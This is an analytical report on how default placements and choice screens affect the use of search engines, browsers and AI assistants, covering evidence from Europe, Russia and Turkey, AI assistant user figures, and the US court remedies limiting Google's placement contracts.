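The European screen reached fewer people. In Russia the menu also appeared on phones people already owned, when they updated their software. In the EEA it never appeared on iPhones, and it appeared on Android phones only during the setup of a new device. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that, as a result, about a third of Android phones had shown it after six quarters.

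Based on these figures, an estimated 95.2 percent of people who saw the menu picked Google, compared with its earlier share of 98.7 percent. If every phone had shown the menu, Google's share would have fallen by about 3.5 points. The estimate relies on several assumptions, including how quickly people throw away old phones, but it suggests that wider coverage would have given Europe only about a third of the effect seen in Russia.

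Most of the remaining difference comes from differences between the rival search engines. Yandex already had almost a third of searches on Russian phones before the menu appeared, so people knew it and many liked it. In most of Europe, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the other alternatives each had well under one percent. In their VoxEU article, the economists conclude that how well people knew a search engine beforehand had a lot to do with whether they picked it.

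The design of the European menu drew many complaints but seems to have mattered less. At first it had four places, one for Google and three for the highest bidders in a quarterly auction. The winners paid Google each time somebody picked them. The economist Michael Ostrovsky showed that the auction favored companies that made the most money from each user over those that people liked best. In September 2021 places became free, and the menu grew to as many as twelve options, with the five most popular in the country at the top. Google's largest rival then appeared far more often, yet Google's share didn't fall any further. A place among the top five didn't help Ecosia or Yandex either.

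The Turkish case is closest to the subject of default contracts because the regulator changed what phone makers could agree to and required nothing of users. In May 2020 Yandex announced that it had become the default on Huawei phones in Turkey. Huawei may have needed a replacement anyway, since American trade restrictions had cut its newer phones off from Google's apps, so it is hard to know how much of Yandex's gain came from the contract rules. But Yandex grew from a share of only 3 percent without a choice menu, so the change of default must have moved many people who would not have sought out Yandex themselves.

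Europe also loosened Google's contracts, but this had almost no effect. From October 2018, phone makers there could license Google's app store without taking its search app or Chrome, but Google kept paying those that placed its products prominently. Decarolis and colleagues suspect that these payments were enough to keep phone makers loyal. The Turkish authority, by contrast, had banned financial incentives that would restore the old restrictions. If they are right, letting phone makers choose another default has little effect while the leading firm can still pay for the position.

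### The newer European screens

Since March 7, 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to show people a menu of browsers. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) used Mozilla's records to compare the number of daily Firefox users in the 27 EU countries and in 43 others from 2022 to 2025. They estimate that, from the fifteenth month on, Firefox had 113 percent more daily users on Apple's devices than it would have had without the law, and 12 percent more on Android.

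The two companies followed the same law in different ways. Apple's menu appeared when anyone opened Safari after a software update, including on phones people already had. Google's appeared mainly on new or reset phones that had Chrome as the default, and Chrome usually kept its place in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen even if the owner picked something else. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by between 33 and 68 percent among Android owners who saw a menu, which is much closer to the Apple result.

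Apple's first version of the menu had a "Not Now" button. In December 2024 it released a stricter version that made people scroll through the whole list and choose. The browser they chose then took Safari's place at the bottom of the screen. People whose default was still Safari saw the menu again. The estimated gain for Firefox rose from 59 percent in the tenth month to 98 percent in the thirteenth. The timing suggests that the new design contributed, though some of the rise may come from asking people twice.

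Much of the apparent conflict between these gains and the tiny effect of Europe's search menu comes from how the researchers count. If 1 percent of European iPhone owners had used Firefox before, a rise of 113 percent would take it to just over 2 percent, a gain of about one percentage point. Rival search engines also made gains that were large relative to their size but hardly noticeable for Google. The study has no data on other browsers, so it can't show whether Safari or Chrome lost users, or whether Firefox gained more than its competitors did.

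Mozilla has an interest in the result. Its *Six Million Selections Later* describes the study as the work of independent researchers, although two of the study's seven authors work for Mozilla. It also reports that people have picked Firefox from the menus more than six million times, and that those who do are five times as likely to keep it. The menu may not have made them loyal, because people who choose Firefox from a list of twelve probably wanted it more than the average person who downloads it to try it out.

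Android users in the EU also choose a search engine from a menu right after choosing a browser. Akesson and colleagues didn't study that menu, so the best evidence on search menus still comes from those shown before 2022.

### Which explanation has the best support?

When a leading product is the default and people hardly know its rivals, the best-supported explanation for the default's effect is mistaken beliefs about those rivals. The strongest single piece of evidence is the experiment that randomly assigned people to choose with or without a trial, and Vásquez Duque found the same with a different method. The small effect of the European search menu also fits this explanation, because a menu does not correct mistaken beliefs.

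Inattention comes second, and it matters most when people prefer something other than the default. Many Russians evidently preferred Yandex but had never got round to switching. Likewise, Edge users who wanted Google stayed on Bing until someone asked them. When most people would choose the default anyway, as with Google on Chrome, a third of them can be inattentive without visibly affecting market shares.

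Switching costs are the explanation with the weakest support, but they have also been tested least well. Allcott and colleagues looked for them on computers, where the settings are a few clicks away, and among people who mostly didn't want to switch. The menus in Russia and on European phones removed both inattention and the effort of changing, so their results don't show how much each one mattered.

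## Do defaults work for AI assistants as they do for search?

In search, the leading product was also the default, so it was hard to tell how much of Google's lead came from its contracts. Among AI assistants, ChatGPT leads without being the default on any major phone, browser or messaging app, while Google, Microsoft and Meta have put their own assistants in front of billions of existing users. If defaults were as powerful as Google's payments to Apple suggest, those assistants should have held ChatGPT back.

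No published field experiment appears to have randomly assigned people different default assistants, as Allcott and colleagues did with search engines. The evidence consists of company announcements, estimates from firms that track apps and websites, surveys, and a court filing.

### What the companies count

| Product | Users | Counted over | Date | Whom the number includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
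| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | a week | December 2026 | Mostly people who opened its app or website |
| Gemini app | 1 billion | a month | October 2026 | People who sought it out and people whose phone opens it |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | a month | May 2025 | People who used it inside any of Meta's apps |
| Google's AI Overviews | 2 billion | a month | July 2025 | People who saw an AI summary above their search results |
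| Microsoft's Copilots | 150 million | a month | October 2025 | Consumers, office workers and programmers |

All five numbers come from the companies. Bloomberg reported OpenAI's numbers, and DoNews repeated them in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Alphabet, Google's parent, gave Gemini's numbers with its quarterly results.

ChatGPT and Gemini look closer in size than they are, because ChatGPT's user total is weekly and Gemini's is monthly. Someone who opens an assistant once every three weeks counts toward its monthly total every month, but toward its weekly total only one week in three. ChatGPT's monthly total must therefore be above 1.2 billion.

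Payment is the clearest sign that someone chose an assistant. In December, OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users, about 8 percent of its weekly users. Earlier, in February, it had 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. If the December figure includes both individual and business customers, the paying share has risen from under 7 percent while the number of weekly users grew by a third.

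### ChatGPT's growth

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and announced more than a billion active users in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*). A developer can evidently become the leader without default placement, at least in a new market where few people have established habits.

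This is more consistent with the search evidence than it seems. The best-supported explanation for Google's hold on search was that people knew little about the alternatives. With assistants, people have to seek out the best-known product, ChatGPT, while the defaults are unfamiliar, so the same lack of knowledge now protects OpenAI.

Apple's release of Siri AI in September 2026 was a partial test of whether defaults work for AI assistants. In November, OpenAI's Adam Fry said that ChatGPT had added 200 million users in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. A much better default assistant on the iPhone therefore did not visibly slow ChatGPT's growth. But the test was mild, because Siri AI was still labeled "beta" and had launched in only some countries.

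### Gemini's growth

Gemini's growth is the best evidence that defaults strongly affect which AI assistants people use. Google's own records, disclosed in the search case in April 2025, show that Gemini had 9 million daily users in October 2024 and 35 million in March 2025. During that period, Google started paying Samsung to pre-install the app. Gemini's daily users nearly quadrupled over those months, while ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled.

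The Samsung contract can explain only part of that. The research firm IDC estimates that Samsung shipped about 60 million phones worldwide in the first quarter of 2025. Most were cheaper models than the Galaxy S25. Gemini had 350 million monthly users by March, so even if every buyer of a Samsung phone that quarter had used it, they would have made up about a sixth of the total.

Google also changed a default it didn't have to pay for. In March 2025 it announced that Gemini would replace the older Google Assistant on most Android phones, and the replacement continued into 2026. People who had been setting timers with Google Assistant became Gemini users without choosing to.

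But Gemini also grew where it had no such advantage. In August 2025 Google added an image editor that became popular on social media. Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, said it gained 23 million first-time users in about two weeks. The app also reached the top of Apple's App Store, although no iPhone button opens it. Similarweb estimates that Gemini's share of visits to AI chatbot websites rose from about 6 percent in January 2025 to more than 21 percent a year later, while ChatGPT's fell from about 87 to 65 percent. A phone's side button opens an app, so it can't have directly caused this gain, although Google does link to Gemini from its other sites.

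Gemini added 350 million monthly users in the year to October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), an increase of 54 percent. ChatGPT's weekly users rose 50 percent in 13 months, from 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in November 2026. Over that period, the assistant with the most default placements grew at about the same rate as the one with almost none.

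Placement has probably brought Gemini many first-time and occasional users, but it is much less clear that it creates regular ones. On recent Galaxy phones, holding down the side button opens Gemini. The user total doesn't distinguish someone who did this once while trying to turn off her phone from someone who talks to Gemini every day.

### Copilot's prominent place in Windows

Copilot has had an icon on the Windows taskbar since 2023, and Windows runs on more than 1.4 billion devices. In October 2025, 150 million people used a Copilot product, equal to about 11 percent of the number of Windows devices. The consumer share must be smaller, because the total includes GitHub Copilot, a tool for programmers, and the version companies buy for their staff.

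The newsletter Newcomer reported in April 2025 that the consumer Copilot had been stuck at about 20 million weekly users, while ChatGPT had 400 million. The Copilot figure came from an internal Microsoft meeting, where executives had no obvious reason to understate it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in January 2026 that daily use of the Copilot app had nearly tripled in a year, but he didn't say from what level.

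Copilot has relied mainly on OpenAI's models, so people who preferred ChatGPT were often choosing between products with similar technology. Model quality therefore can't explain most of the gap between them. App design, reputation and ChatGPT's head start are better explanations.

In March 2026 Microsoft said it would remove some of the Copilot buttons it had added to Windows apps such as Notepad and Photos. Nearly every PC owner could see the buttons, but that did not create a need for Copilot, just as the strip of links Microsoft put on the desktop in 1997 did not create a need for what it linked to.

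Copilot's case is limited evidence about defaults, though, because many people use Windows at work, where an employer may block the consumer version, and a person at a keyboard can open ChatGPT in a browser in seconds. A default could matter more on a phone, and still more on a speaker.

### ChatGPT inside Siri

OpenAI got one prominent position through Apple's integration of ChatGPT. On September 23, 2026, in its defense against xAI's lawsuit, OpenAI told a court that the integration had "dramatically underperformed". OpenAI had expected a "halo effect" from Apple's brand. A month after the launch, it cut its forecast of how many weekly users the deal would add, and by the summer of 2025 it had concluded that the integration was failing, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026).

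OpenAI partly blamed the setup. A user needed one of the newer iPhones with Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, turned on. She also had to enable ChatGPT, which was off by default. Even then, Siri asked for permission before passing anything to ChatGPT, unless she had changed another setting.

Losses at each step compound. If half the people who reached each of four steps had gone on to the next, only one in sixteen would have completed them all. The one-half figure is invented because the key numbers are redacted in the court papers, as Homola (2026) notes in *Propadák jako alibi?* (Czech for "A flop as an alibi?"). The main reason for caution is the one the title suggests, that the flop may be serving as an alibi.

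OpenAI stood to gain from describing the deal as a failure. It argues against xAI that an arrangement few people used can't have restricted competition much (InternetUA, *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri*, 2026). It made the statement while asking the judge to decide the case before trial (Mendes, *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration*, 2026).

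The general claim is still believable. OpenAI lowered its forecast in January 2025, seven months before xAI sued, when its only reason to do so was poor numbers. The executive who complained to Bloomberg in May 2026 gave a similar account, and was trying to pressure Apple, not fend off xAI. Outsiders can't check how poor the numbers were.

xAI's own estimate went to the other extreme. Its complaint suggested that the integration could give OpenAI up to 55 percent of all the prompts that people send to chatbots. OpenAI said xAI had apparently reached this number by dividing Siri's 1.5 billion daily requests by the 2.7 billion that chatbots received, according to *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration*, an Ars Technica article from October 2025. That treats every request to Siri, including those to set an alarm, as one that ChatGPT would answer. OpenAI objected that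 the feature reached only people with the latest iPhones who had opted in.

The episode is weak evidence against the power of defaults, because Siri was the default and ChatGPT was only an optional extra behind it. The result fits the view that people seldom go through several steps to reach a product. Many iPhone owners who wanted ChatGPT also had its app on their home screen, and opening it was quicker than going through Siri. According to MacRumors, xAI argued that a downloaded app can't match an assistant built into Siri, but iPhone owners don't seem to have valued the convenience of the built-in version much.

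The weakness may also lie with Apple's features in general. TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’* interprets the filing to mean that hardly anyone was using Apple Intelligence. If so, the ChatGPT extension within it could not have become popular.

### Assistants inside search and messaging

Some placements require no decision from the user. Google shows AI Overviews for many searches and offers no setting to turn them off. The Reuters Institute, a research center at Oxford, surveyed about 12,000 people in six countries in the summer of 2025. In the previous week, 54 percent had seen an AI answer in a search engine, while 34 percent had used any generative AI tool and 22 percent had used ChatGPT. More people had therefore encountered AI through a search engine than by opening an AI tool themselves.

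The Pew Research Center measured what people do with these answers, using March 2025 browsing records from 900 American adults. About 18 percent of their 69,000 Google searches produced a summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of the pages with a summary and 15 percent of those without one. They also stopped browsing more often after a page with a summary. Some of the difference comes from the kind of question, since Google shows summaries more often for long queries that a paragraph can answer. But the study recorded behavior, so it doesn't depend on what people remembered or were willing to say.

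AI Mode, a part of Google's search engine where people hold a conversation, is closer to an assistant than a search summary is. It had 75 million daily users in October 2025, five months after Google opened it to everyone in the United States. According to Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, people type queries about three times as long there as in traditional search, which suggests that they know they are talking to something different. Few new assistants have gained that many daily users so quickly, most likely because AI Mode has a tab on the world's most visited website.

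People have kept using ChatGPT despite AI answers in search, and they still use Google heavily. Fry estimated that ChatGPT received about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, but did not explain how he compared them. Alphabet said in October 2026 that the number of Google searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Follow-up questions in AI Mode may account for some of that growth.

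Meta AI is the clearest example of the gap between reach and preference. Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that a billion people used it each month, nearly all inside the company's older apps. Similarweb estimated that Meta's separate AI app had 2.7 million daily users in October 2025. Even if only a tenth of the billion used Meta AI on a typical day, the separate app would have had less than 3 percent as many daily users as the version inside the other apps. These figures suggest that very few people would have looked for Meta AI on their own. They don't prove that people dislike it, because those who already have it in WhatsApp have little reason to download it again.

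### Using several assistants, and leaving one

People try several assistants, as they try several search engines, but most seem to have a main one. In a Pew survey of 1,458 American teenagers in the fall of 2025, 64 percent used AI chatbots. The shares were 59 percent for ChatGPT, 23 for Gemini, 20 for Meta AI, 14 for Copilot, 9 for Character.ai and 3 for Claude. These add up to 128 percent, so teenagers who used chatbots had used two of these products on average. Samsung's claim that nearly eight in ten people rely on more than two looks high by comparison. Pew asked whether teenagers ever used each product, though, so trying one once counted the same as using it daily.

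Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, used tracking data, which are better suited to the question. In December 2025 it reported that fewer than one in ten weekly ChatGPT users also visited another large developer's assistant, and that only 9 percent of paying consumers paid for more than one. By March 2026 it found that about a fifth of ChatGPT's weekly web users also used Gemini in the same week. The December and March usage figures cover different groups of people, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

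Even a fifth is far more than in search, where fewer than 2 percent of sessions included both Google and Bing, although people have many more chances to use two services in a week than in a single session.

Shares have moved faster among AI assistants than they ever did in search. Apptopia estimates that ChatGPT's share of daily users of chatbot apps in the United States fell from 69 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent a year later, while Gemini's rose from 15 to 25 percent and Grok's from 2 to 15 percent. 华侨网's *OpenAI：严重不及预期，对苹果失望* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the court its share had fallen as competitors gained. That claim helps OpenAI's defense, but it is consistent with Apptopia's outside estimate. Grok gained share even though no phone maker offers it as the default, but Musk does promote it on X.

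Some people quickly left ChatGPT in early 2026, after OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of Defense that angered many users. On February 28, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous day's rate, according to the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. Downloads of Claude, which had no default placement anywhere, rose by about half that day, and it became the most downloaded free app on American iPhones. But ChatGPT kept growing, from 900 million weekly users in February to over a billion in July, so the people who left were a small minority.

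### Memory as a switching cost

A search engine works nearly as well for a new user as for a regular one, but assistants increasingly work better for regular users. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a paying user's past conversations, and free users got a lighter version that June. Someone who has told it about her job, her children's allergies and a half-finished novel would have to explain all of it again to another assistant. ChatGPT can also read a user's Gmail and Google Calendar with permission, and since January 2026 Gemini has been able to link Gmail, photos and search history.

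Losing stored memory and losing access to other apps can affect the choice to switch assistants differently. In the earlier invented example, a person valued a rival assistant at 50 cents more every two weeks, which is worth $50 to her today. Suppose the rival is worth $1 less to her every two weeks for the six months it needs to catch up on her history. That loss comes to about $12 today, so she should still switch. Suppose instead that the rival can never read her messages, because the phone's maker reserves that access for its own assistant, and that this also makes the rival worth $1 less to her every two weeks. That loss never ends and amounts to $100 today, so she should stay.

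Developers have begun to reduce the first obstacle to switching. In March 2026 Anthropic and Google each released a way to import memories from another assistant. The user pastes a prompt into the old assistant, which lists what it has stored about her, and she then copies the list into the new one. Google also accepts a file of past chats. The list will miss details that the old assistant could have found in the full conversations, but it should shorten the months the new assistant needs to catch up. Only the distributor can remove the second obstacle.

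Nobody appears to have measured how many people stay with an assistant because of its memory. Memory favors the first assistant a person uses a lot, which for most people so far has been ChatGPT, so it weakens the pull of a new default on them. For someone who has never used an assistant, memory can instead strengthen the default, because the phone's default assistant has the first chance to store information about them.

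Most of the about 6 billion people online don't yet use ChatGPT weekly, and developers seem to think they are worth paying to reach. In July 2025 the Indian carrier Airtel offered its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity's paid plan, and Perplexity passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free iPhone app in India. That October Google offered customers of Jio, a larger Indian carrier, 18 free months of its paid Gemini plan. These offers resemble the paid trial of Bing more than a default, because they give people a reason to use the product. Download counts don't measure how many people kept using it.

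### Which placements move use?

| Placement | What the user must do | Example | Likely effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that appears unasked | Nothing | AI Overviews | Very large reach, though people may only read |
| Box or tab in an app people already use | Type where they already type | AI Mode, Meta AI in WhatsApp | Large |
| Button, key or wake phrase | Decide to ask an assistant | Gemini on Galaxy phones, the Copilot key | Uncertain on phones, small on PCs |
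| Pre-installed app icon | Notice it and open it | Gemini app on Android | Probably small alone |
| Optional extension | Find a setting and opt in | ChatGPT in Siri | Very small |

The effort required explains part of this order, and the rest depends on whether the person was already trying to do something an assistant could do. People who type a question into Google want an answer, so an assistant placed there can take over a task they have already started. A keyboard key that opens an assistant helps only people who have already thought of asking one, and many of them already have a particular assistant in mind.

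The estimates for buttons are the least certain. Most of the evidence comes from Copilot, which is on computers, and Gemini's figures combine use of its button with use of its app, its website and its place in Chrome. This uncertainty matters most on Galaxy phones, where Google pays for its place. Google can see how many people open Gemini from a Galaxy's side button and how many come back the next day, so it presumably knows what the position is worth. But it may also be paying partly to keep ChatGPT off the button.

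## How does US antitrust law now limit these contracts?

The limits on default placement contracts come from the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and forbids a monopolist from protecting its position by shutting rivals out. The United States has no statute specifically about these contracts. Judges apply the Act one lawsuit at a time, so a contract that is illegal for one firm may be legal for another. So far only Google is under a court order restricting its contracts for AI assistants. Google can still pay Samsung to have the side button on a Galaxy phone open Google's assistant, but it can't pay Samsung to leave ChatGPT off the phone.

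### What Google may and may not sign

Judge Amit Mehta decided in September 2025 what Google had to change after losing the search case. He set the binding terms on December 5 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025). The terms took effect on February 3, 2026, and apply to devices sold in the United States. They cover Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and Google's generative AI products, chiefly the Gemini app. The table shows how they apply to offers Google might make to Samsung.

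| Google's offer | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Payment for Gemini to open from the side button, for one year | Yes |
| The same payment under a three-year contract | No |
| Payment on condition that Samsung doesn't install ChatGPT | No |
| Payment for Gemini on condition that Google's search box is also on the phone | No |
| Payment for Gemini on one phone on condition that other phones have it too | No |
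| The Play Store or Google Maps, on condition that Samsung installs Gemini | No |

Payment here means anything of value, including technical support, marketing help and better licensing terms. Google can't get around the rules by offering early access to new features instead of cash. Two phones of the same model count as separate devices, so Samsung could sell the side-button placement on half of its Galaxy S26s to Google and on the other half to another company.

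Google asked the court to ban only agreements that contain a forbidden condition. In the *Memorandum Opinion* he issued with the judgment, Mehta noted that this would let Google impose a condition without putting it in a contract, for example by declining to license the Play Store to a phone maker that wouldn't install Google Search. He therefore banned the condition itself, whether or not it appears in a contract. Google also proposed looser rules for Gemini that would have let it tie Google Maps or YouTube to the app. Mehta called this a "semantic head fake" and rejected it.

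Apple has the same freedom as the makers of Android phones. Google may pay to be the default in Safari, but it can't make the payment depend on what opens from Siri or on what Apple does on another device. Apple must also be free to promote other firms' assistants.

In September Mehta had announced a ban on "any exclusive contract" for the four products, but the judgment has no such general clause. The plaintiffs asked for one, and he refused because federal rules require an injunction to describe exactly what it forbids. Google could invent a form of exclusivity that the judgment doesn't list, and the plaintiffs would then have to go back to court. The risk seems small, because the plaintiffs' own lawyer told Mehta that he couldn't name an exclusive deal that would still be allowed if Apple and the browser makers got the same flexibility as everyone else, which they did.

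Larger gaps lie outside placement contracts. Google may put Gemini wherever it likes in its own products, and Chromebooks are exempt. The one-year limit probably does not cover model supply either. Apple and Google announced their multi-year Gemini agreement five weeks after the judgment, so they evidently believed it allowed Apple to pay for a model and sell the assistant under its own name.

### Why a search case reached an AI app

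No witness at the 2023 trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the April 2025 remedies hearing did. Judge Mehta wrote in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025) that the hearing became as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to generative AI as about search.

Google objected that Gemini had played no part in the violation and that it had no power in the market for assistants. Market estimates supported the second point. OpenAI put its own share of the US market at about 85 percent in December 2024 and Gemini's at 7 percent. Google estimated that in March 2025 people sent Gemini 140 million queries a day and ChatGPT 1.2 billion. Google's lawyers added that Microsoft was free to tie Copilot to its other products.

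Mehta answered that people ask chatbots many of the questions they used to type into a search engine, and that a court may forbid conduct of the same type as the violation, not only the violation itself. He relied on the Microsoft case, in which the courts extended the remedy to newer technologies that could do a job similar to the browser's. He had seen no evidence that Microsoft ties Copilot to other products, and wrote that even if it did, the remedy was meant to let others compete, not to keep Google level with its competitors.

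Among AI products, the judge limited the order to those whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. The plaintiffs' definition would also have covered the AI features in Gmail and Google Photos, which have nothing to do with search.

The evidence that assistants compete with search was mixed. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But AI Overviews had raised the number of American searches by 1.5 to 2 percent. If assistants turn out to be a separate market, the court has restricted a challenger but not the leader. The better argument for extending the restrictions to assistants is that Google was already paying Samsung a share of revenue to place Gemini, as it had for search. A rule that covered only search would have let Google repeat the same contracts with a new product.

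### Why the judge let the payments continue

The plaintiffs also asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, stop nearly all search-related payments to distributors, show people choice screens, and sell Android later if competition didn't recover, but he refused all four requests.

An appeals court ruled in the Microsoft case that a judge needs clearer proof of cause before breaking up a company than before restricting its conduct. Because Google's quality had also helped it stay dominant, Mehta couldn't attribute enough of the dominance to the contracts to order a sale. He also declined to require choice screens, because he found no proof that they increase competition among search engines and because, under precedent, judges should avoid designing products.

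Whether to ban the payments was a harder question. Mehta agreed that a ban could open the market, because distributors would have to look to other search engines for income and Apple might build its own. But he objected that, in the meantime, most distributors would probably keep Google because their customers want it, and Google would get the position for free. He estimated that Google would save tens of billions of dollars on Apple alone.

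Other distributors might sign with a weaker search engine, but they would earn less, because many users would switch back to Google and rivals would offer less once they no longer had to bid against it. Mehta wrote that this could lead to fewer new features from Apple, less competition from small browsers, less investment in the United States by Android phone makers, and higher phone prices. He could not say that any of these would happen, but he thought the risk was "far from small".

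Generative AI then gave Mehta a reason for restraint. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had testified in 2023 that investors treated internet search as the "biggest no fly zone" in Silicon Valley. Two years later, they were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into firms whose products threatened search. Mehta thought these firms could compete with Google better than any search company had in decades, except perhaps Microsoft, and this gave him "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors for distribution". He admitted that continued payments might weaken his other remedies, and said he was prepared to revisit a payment ban if competition didn't substantially recover.

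Mehta treated AI firms as vulnerable enough to need protection from Google's contracts and strong enough to compete with its bids. Both can be true, but the second is a prediction, and little evidence has emerged since to support it. Perplexity has gained better placement. Its 2025 deal with Motorola left it off the home screen and without a wake phrase, but in 2026 Samsung gave it a wake phrase on the Galaxy S26. However, no AI developer is publicly known to have outbid Google for the main button on a leading phone.

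### What the one-year limit changes for a phone maker

Mehta found at the first trial that Google's partners tended to renew without seriously considering anyone else, partly because the contracts were long and hard to leave. Google offered to let partners opt out of multiyear contracts every year without a fee. The plaintiffs replied that Google could still discourage partners from leaving, for instance by raising the payment each year. Under a contract that paid $200 million, then $250 million, then $300 million, a partner that left after the first year would give up the two largest payments. Mehta chose a fixed end date, which is also easier to enforce because nobody has to judge whether a partner could realistically have opted out.

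In the earlier invented example, the incumbent pays a phone maker $240 million a year, or $6 for each of the 40 million owners who use whatever the default is. Suppose a rival launches an excellent assistant two months into the contract. Under a three-year contract, it would have to wait 34 months to bid for the default. Now that the contract can last only one year, it has to wait 10. It also knows the date in advance, so it can raise the money and prepare an offer.

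The ban on tying one device to another may help the rival more. Suppose the rival can afford the default on only 10 million of the phones, and 4 million of their owners follow the default. If the incumbent paid on an all-or-nothing basis, selling the default on those phones to the rival would cost the phone maker the whole $240 million, so the rival would have to offer $60 for each follower. With separate payments, the phone maker would lose only $24 million, so the rival could win with an offer of just over $6 per follower. A developer that is popular with one group, such as buyers of a business phone, could pay that even if it couldn't match the incumbent across the whole range.

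The limit also applies only to Google, so OpenAI or Perplexity may offer a phone maker three years of guaranteed income. A phone maker that values certainty might accept a little less per year in return.

The one-year limit doesn't change who can pay the most. In the example, the incumbent earns $10 from each user and the rival $6, so the incumbent outbids the rival again every January. Its product may also have improved with another year of use. Mehta likewise wrote that search distributors were likely to keep Google as their main default even with their new freedom.

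A yearly contract also does not always strengthen the phone maker. If no rival bids, the incumbent in the example will pay at most $100 million, the value of the users it would lose if the phone maker showed a menu. A long contract would have locked in the higher price. Mehta thought regular expiry would give distributors leverage they had lacked, but that leverage depends on a rival making an offer.

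A rival that wins a one-year contract may also gain less than it seems to. If the contract covers only new phones and people keep a phone for four years, it reaches about a quarter of the phones in use. Some of the people who buy those phones will already have a year or more of conversations stored in Gemini.

The first full round of renewals is now under way. Google couldn't keep any contract longer than one year in force after February 3, 2026, so every US placement deal then in force must end by February 3, 2027. Read literally, this limit also cut short the US part of Google's two-year Gemini contract with Samsung.

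### Data sharing and the committee

Mehta wrote that his decision to allow payments made data sharing more important. If rivals can't outbid Google, they have to win with a better product, and he thought they couldn't build one without some of the data that Google's contracts had kept from them.

Google must give qualified competitors a list of the web pages in its search index. The list includes each page's address, when Google first found it and last visited it, and a spam score, but not the page's contents. Competitors get this list once. They get, at least twice, records of what Americans searched for and how they responded to the results, from the data used for two of Google's ranking systems. Google charges them only what it costs to supply the data. It does not have to share its advertising data, its database of facts about people and places, or the data it uses to train Gemini.

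Competitors may also show Google's search results to their users for five years, for up to 40 percent of their US queries in the first year and a falling share after that.

These measures could help AI assistants as well as search engines. An assistant that answers a question about today's news has to look it up in a search index, a step developers call grounding. Witnesses described an "80-20 problem" in which a new company can fairly soon build an index that answers 80 percent of queries, but the remaining 20 percent depend on obscure pages that are hard to find. Mehta named OpenAI among the companies that would have no trouble proving each year that they still qualify.

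Kevin Murphy, Google's economist, argued that the company would invest less if it had to share the results. The plaintiffs' expert, Dr. Chipty, expected Google to invest more, because it would have to stay ahead of better rivals. Mehta sided mostly with the plaintiffs, but reduced the data Google must share to protect its incentives. Allcott and colleagues' simulation suggests that sharing search data would hardly change Google's share of search. The simulation didn't cover assistants, which may have more to gain because they start without an index of Google's size.

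Google apparently didn't have to share any of this data before the fall of 2026. It asked Mehta to pause data sharing during its appeal. In May he refused, because nobody had settled the license terms, the privacy safeguards or who would qualify, so Google couldn't yet show that it would suffer harm (MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*). Google may ask again. According to PYMNTS, it didn't ask him to pause the limits on contracts, which have applied since February.

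A five-member Technical Committee checks whether Google complies. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. Members must be experts in fields such as software, AI, economics or privacy, and normally can't have worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months. They can question Google's staff and read its documents and source code, and Google pays for their work.

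A developer that suspects Google of tying Gemini to the Play Store can complain to the committee. The committee investigates and reports to the plaintiffs, every three months for the first three years. Its members can't speak publicly about their work, and what they learn is confidential, so the public will probably hear about a violation only if the plaintiffs take it to court.

The judgment lasts six years, until February 2032. If the plaintiffs find that Google broke the terms during that time, they have four more years to sue and can ask for at least four more years of restrictions. Six years is long for this market, given that ChatGPT is only four years old.

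### The appeals

Both sides have appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the court that decided the Microsoft case in 2001. In its opening brief from May 2026, Google asked the court to throw out the whole loss, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. The core of Google's argument is that people use Google because they want to, as its vice president Lee-Anne Mulholland wrote in January in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026).

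In October, Google argued on appeal that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Few dispute that rule, but the parties disagree about whether paying for exclusive defaults was competition on the merits. Judge Mehta rejected Google's quality defense, using the standard the same appeals court set in 2001. If Google wins the appeal, the limits on its Gemini contracts will lose their legal basis, since they exist only to remedy the search violation.

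The federal government defends the verdict and wants a tougher remedy. In its July 28 brief, it argues that Mehta "committed one legal error" in rejecting the payment ban because he never determined whether a ban was needed, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). The government seems to object that he weighed the harm to Apple and others before deciding how much the ban mattered for restoring competition. If the appeals court agrees, Mehta would probably have to reconsider the ban, and he could still refuse it.

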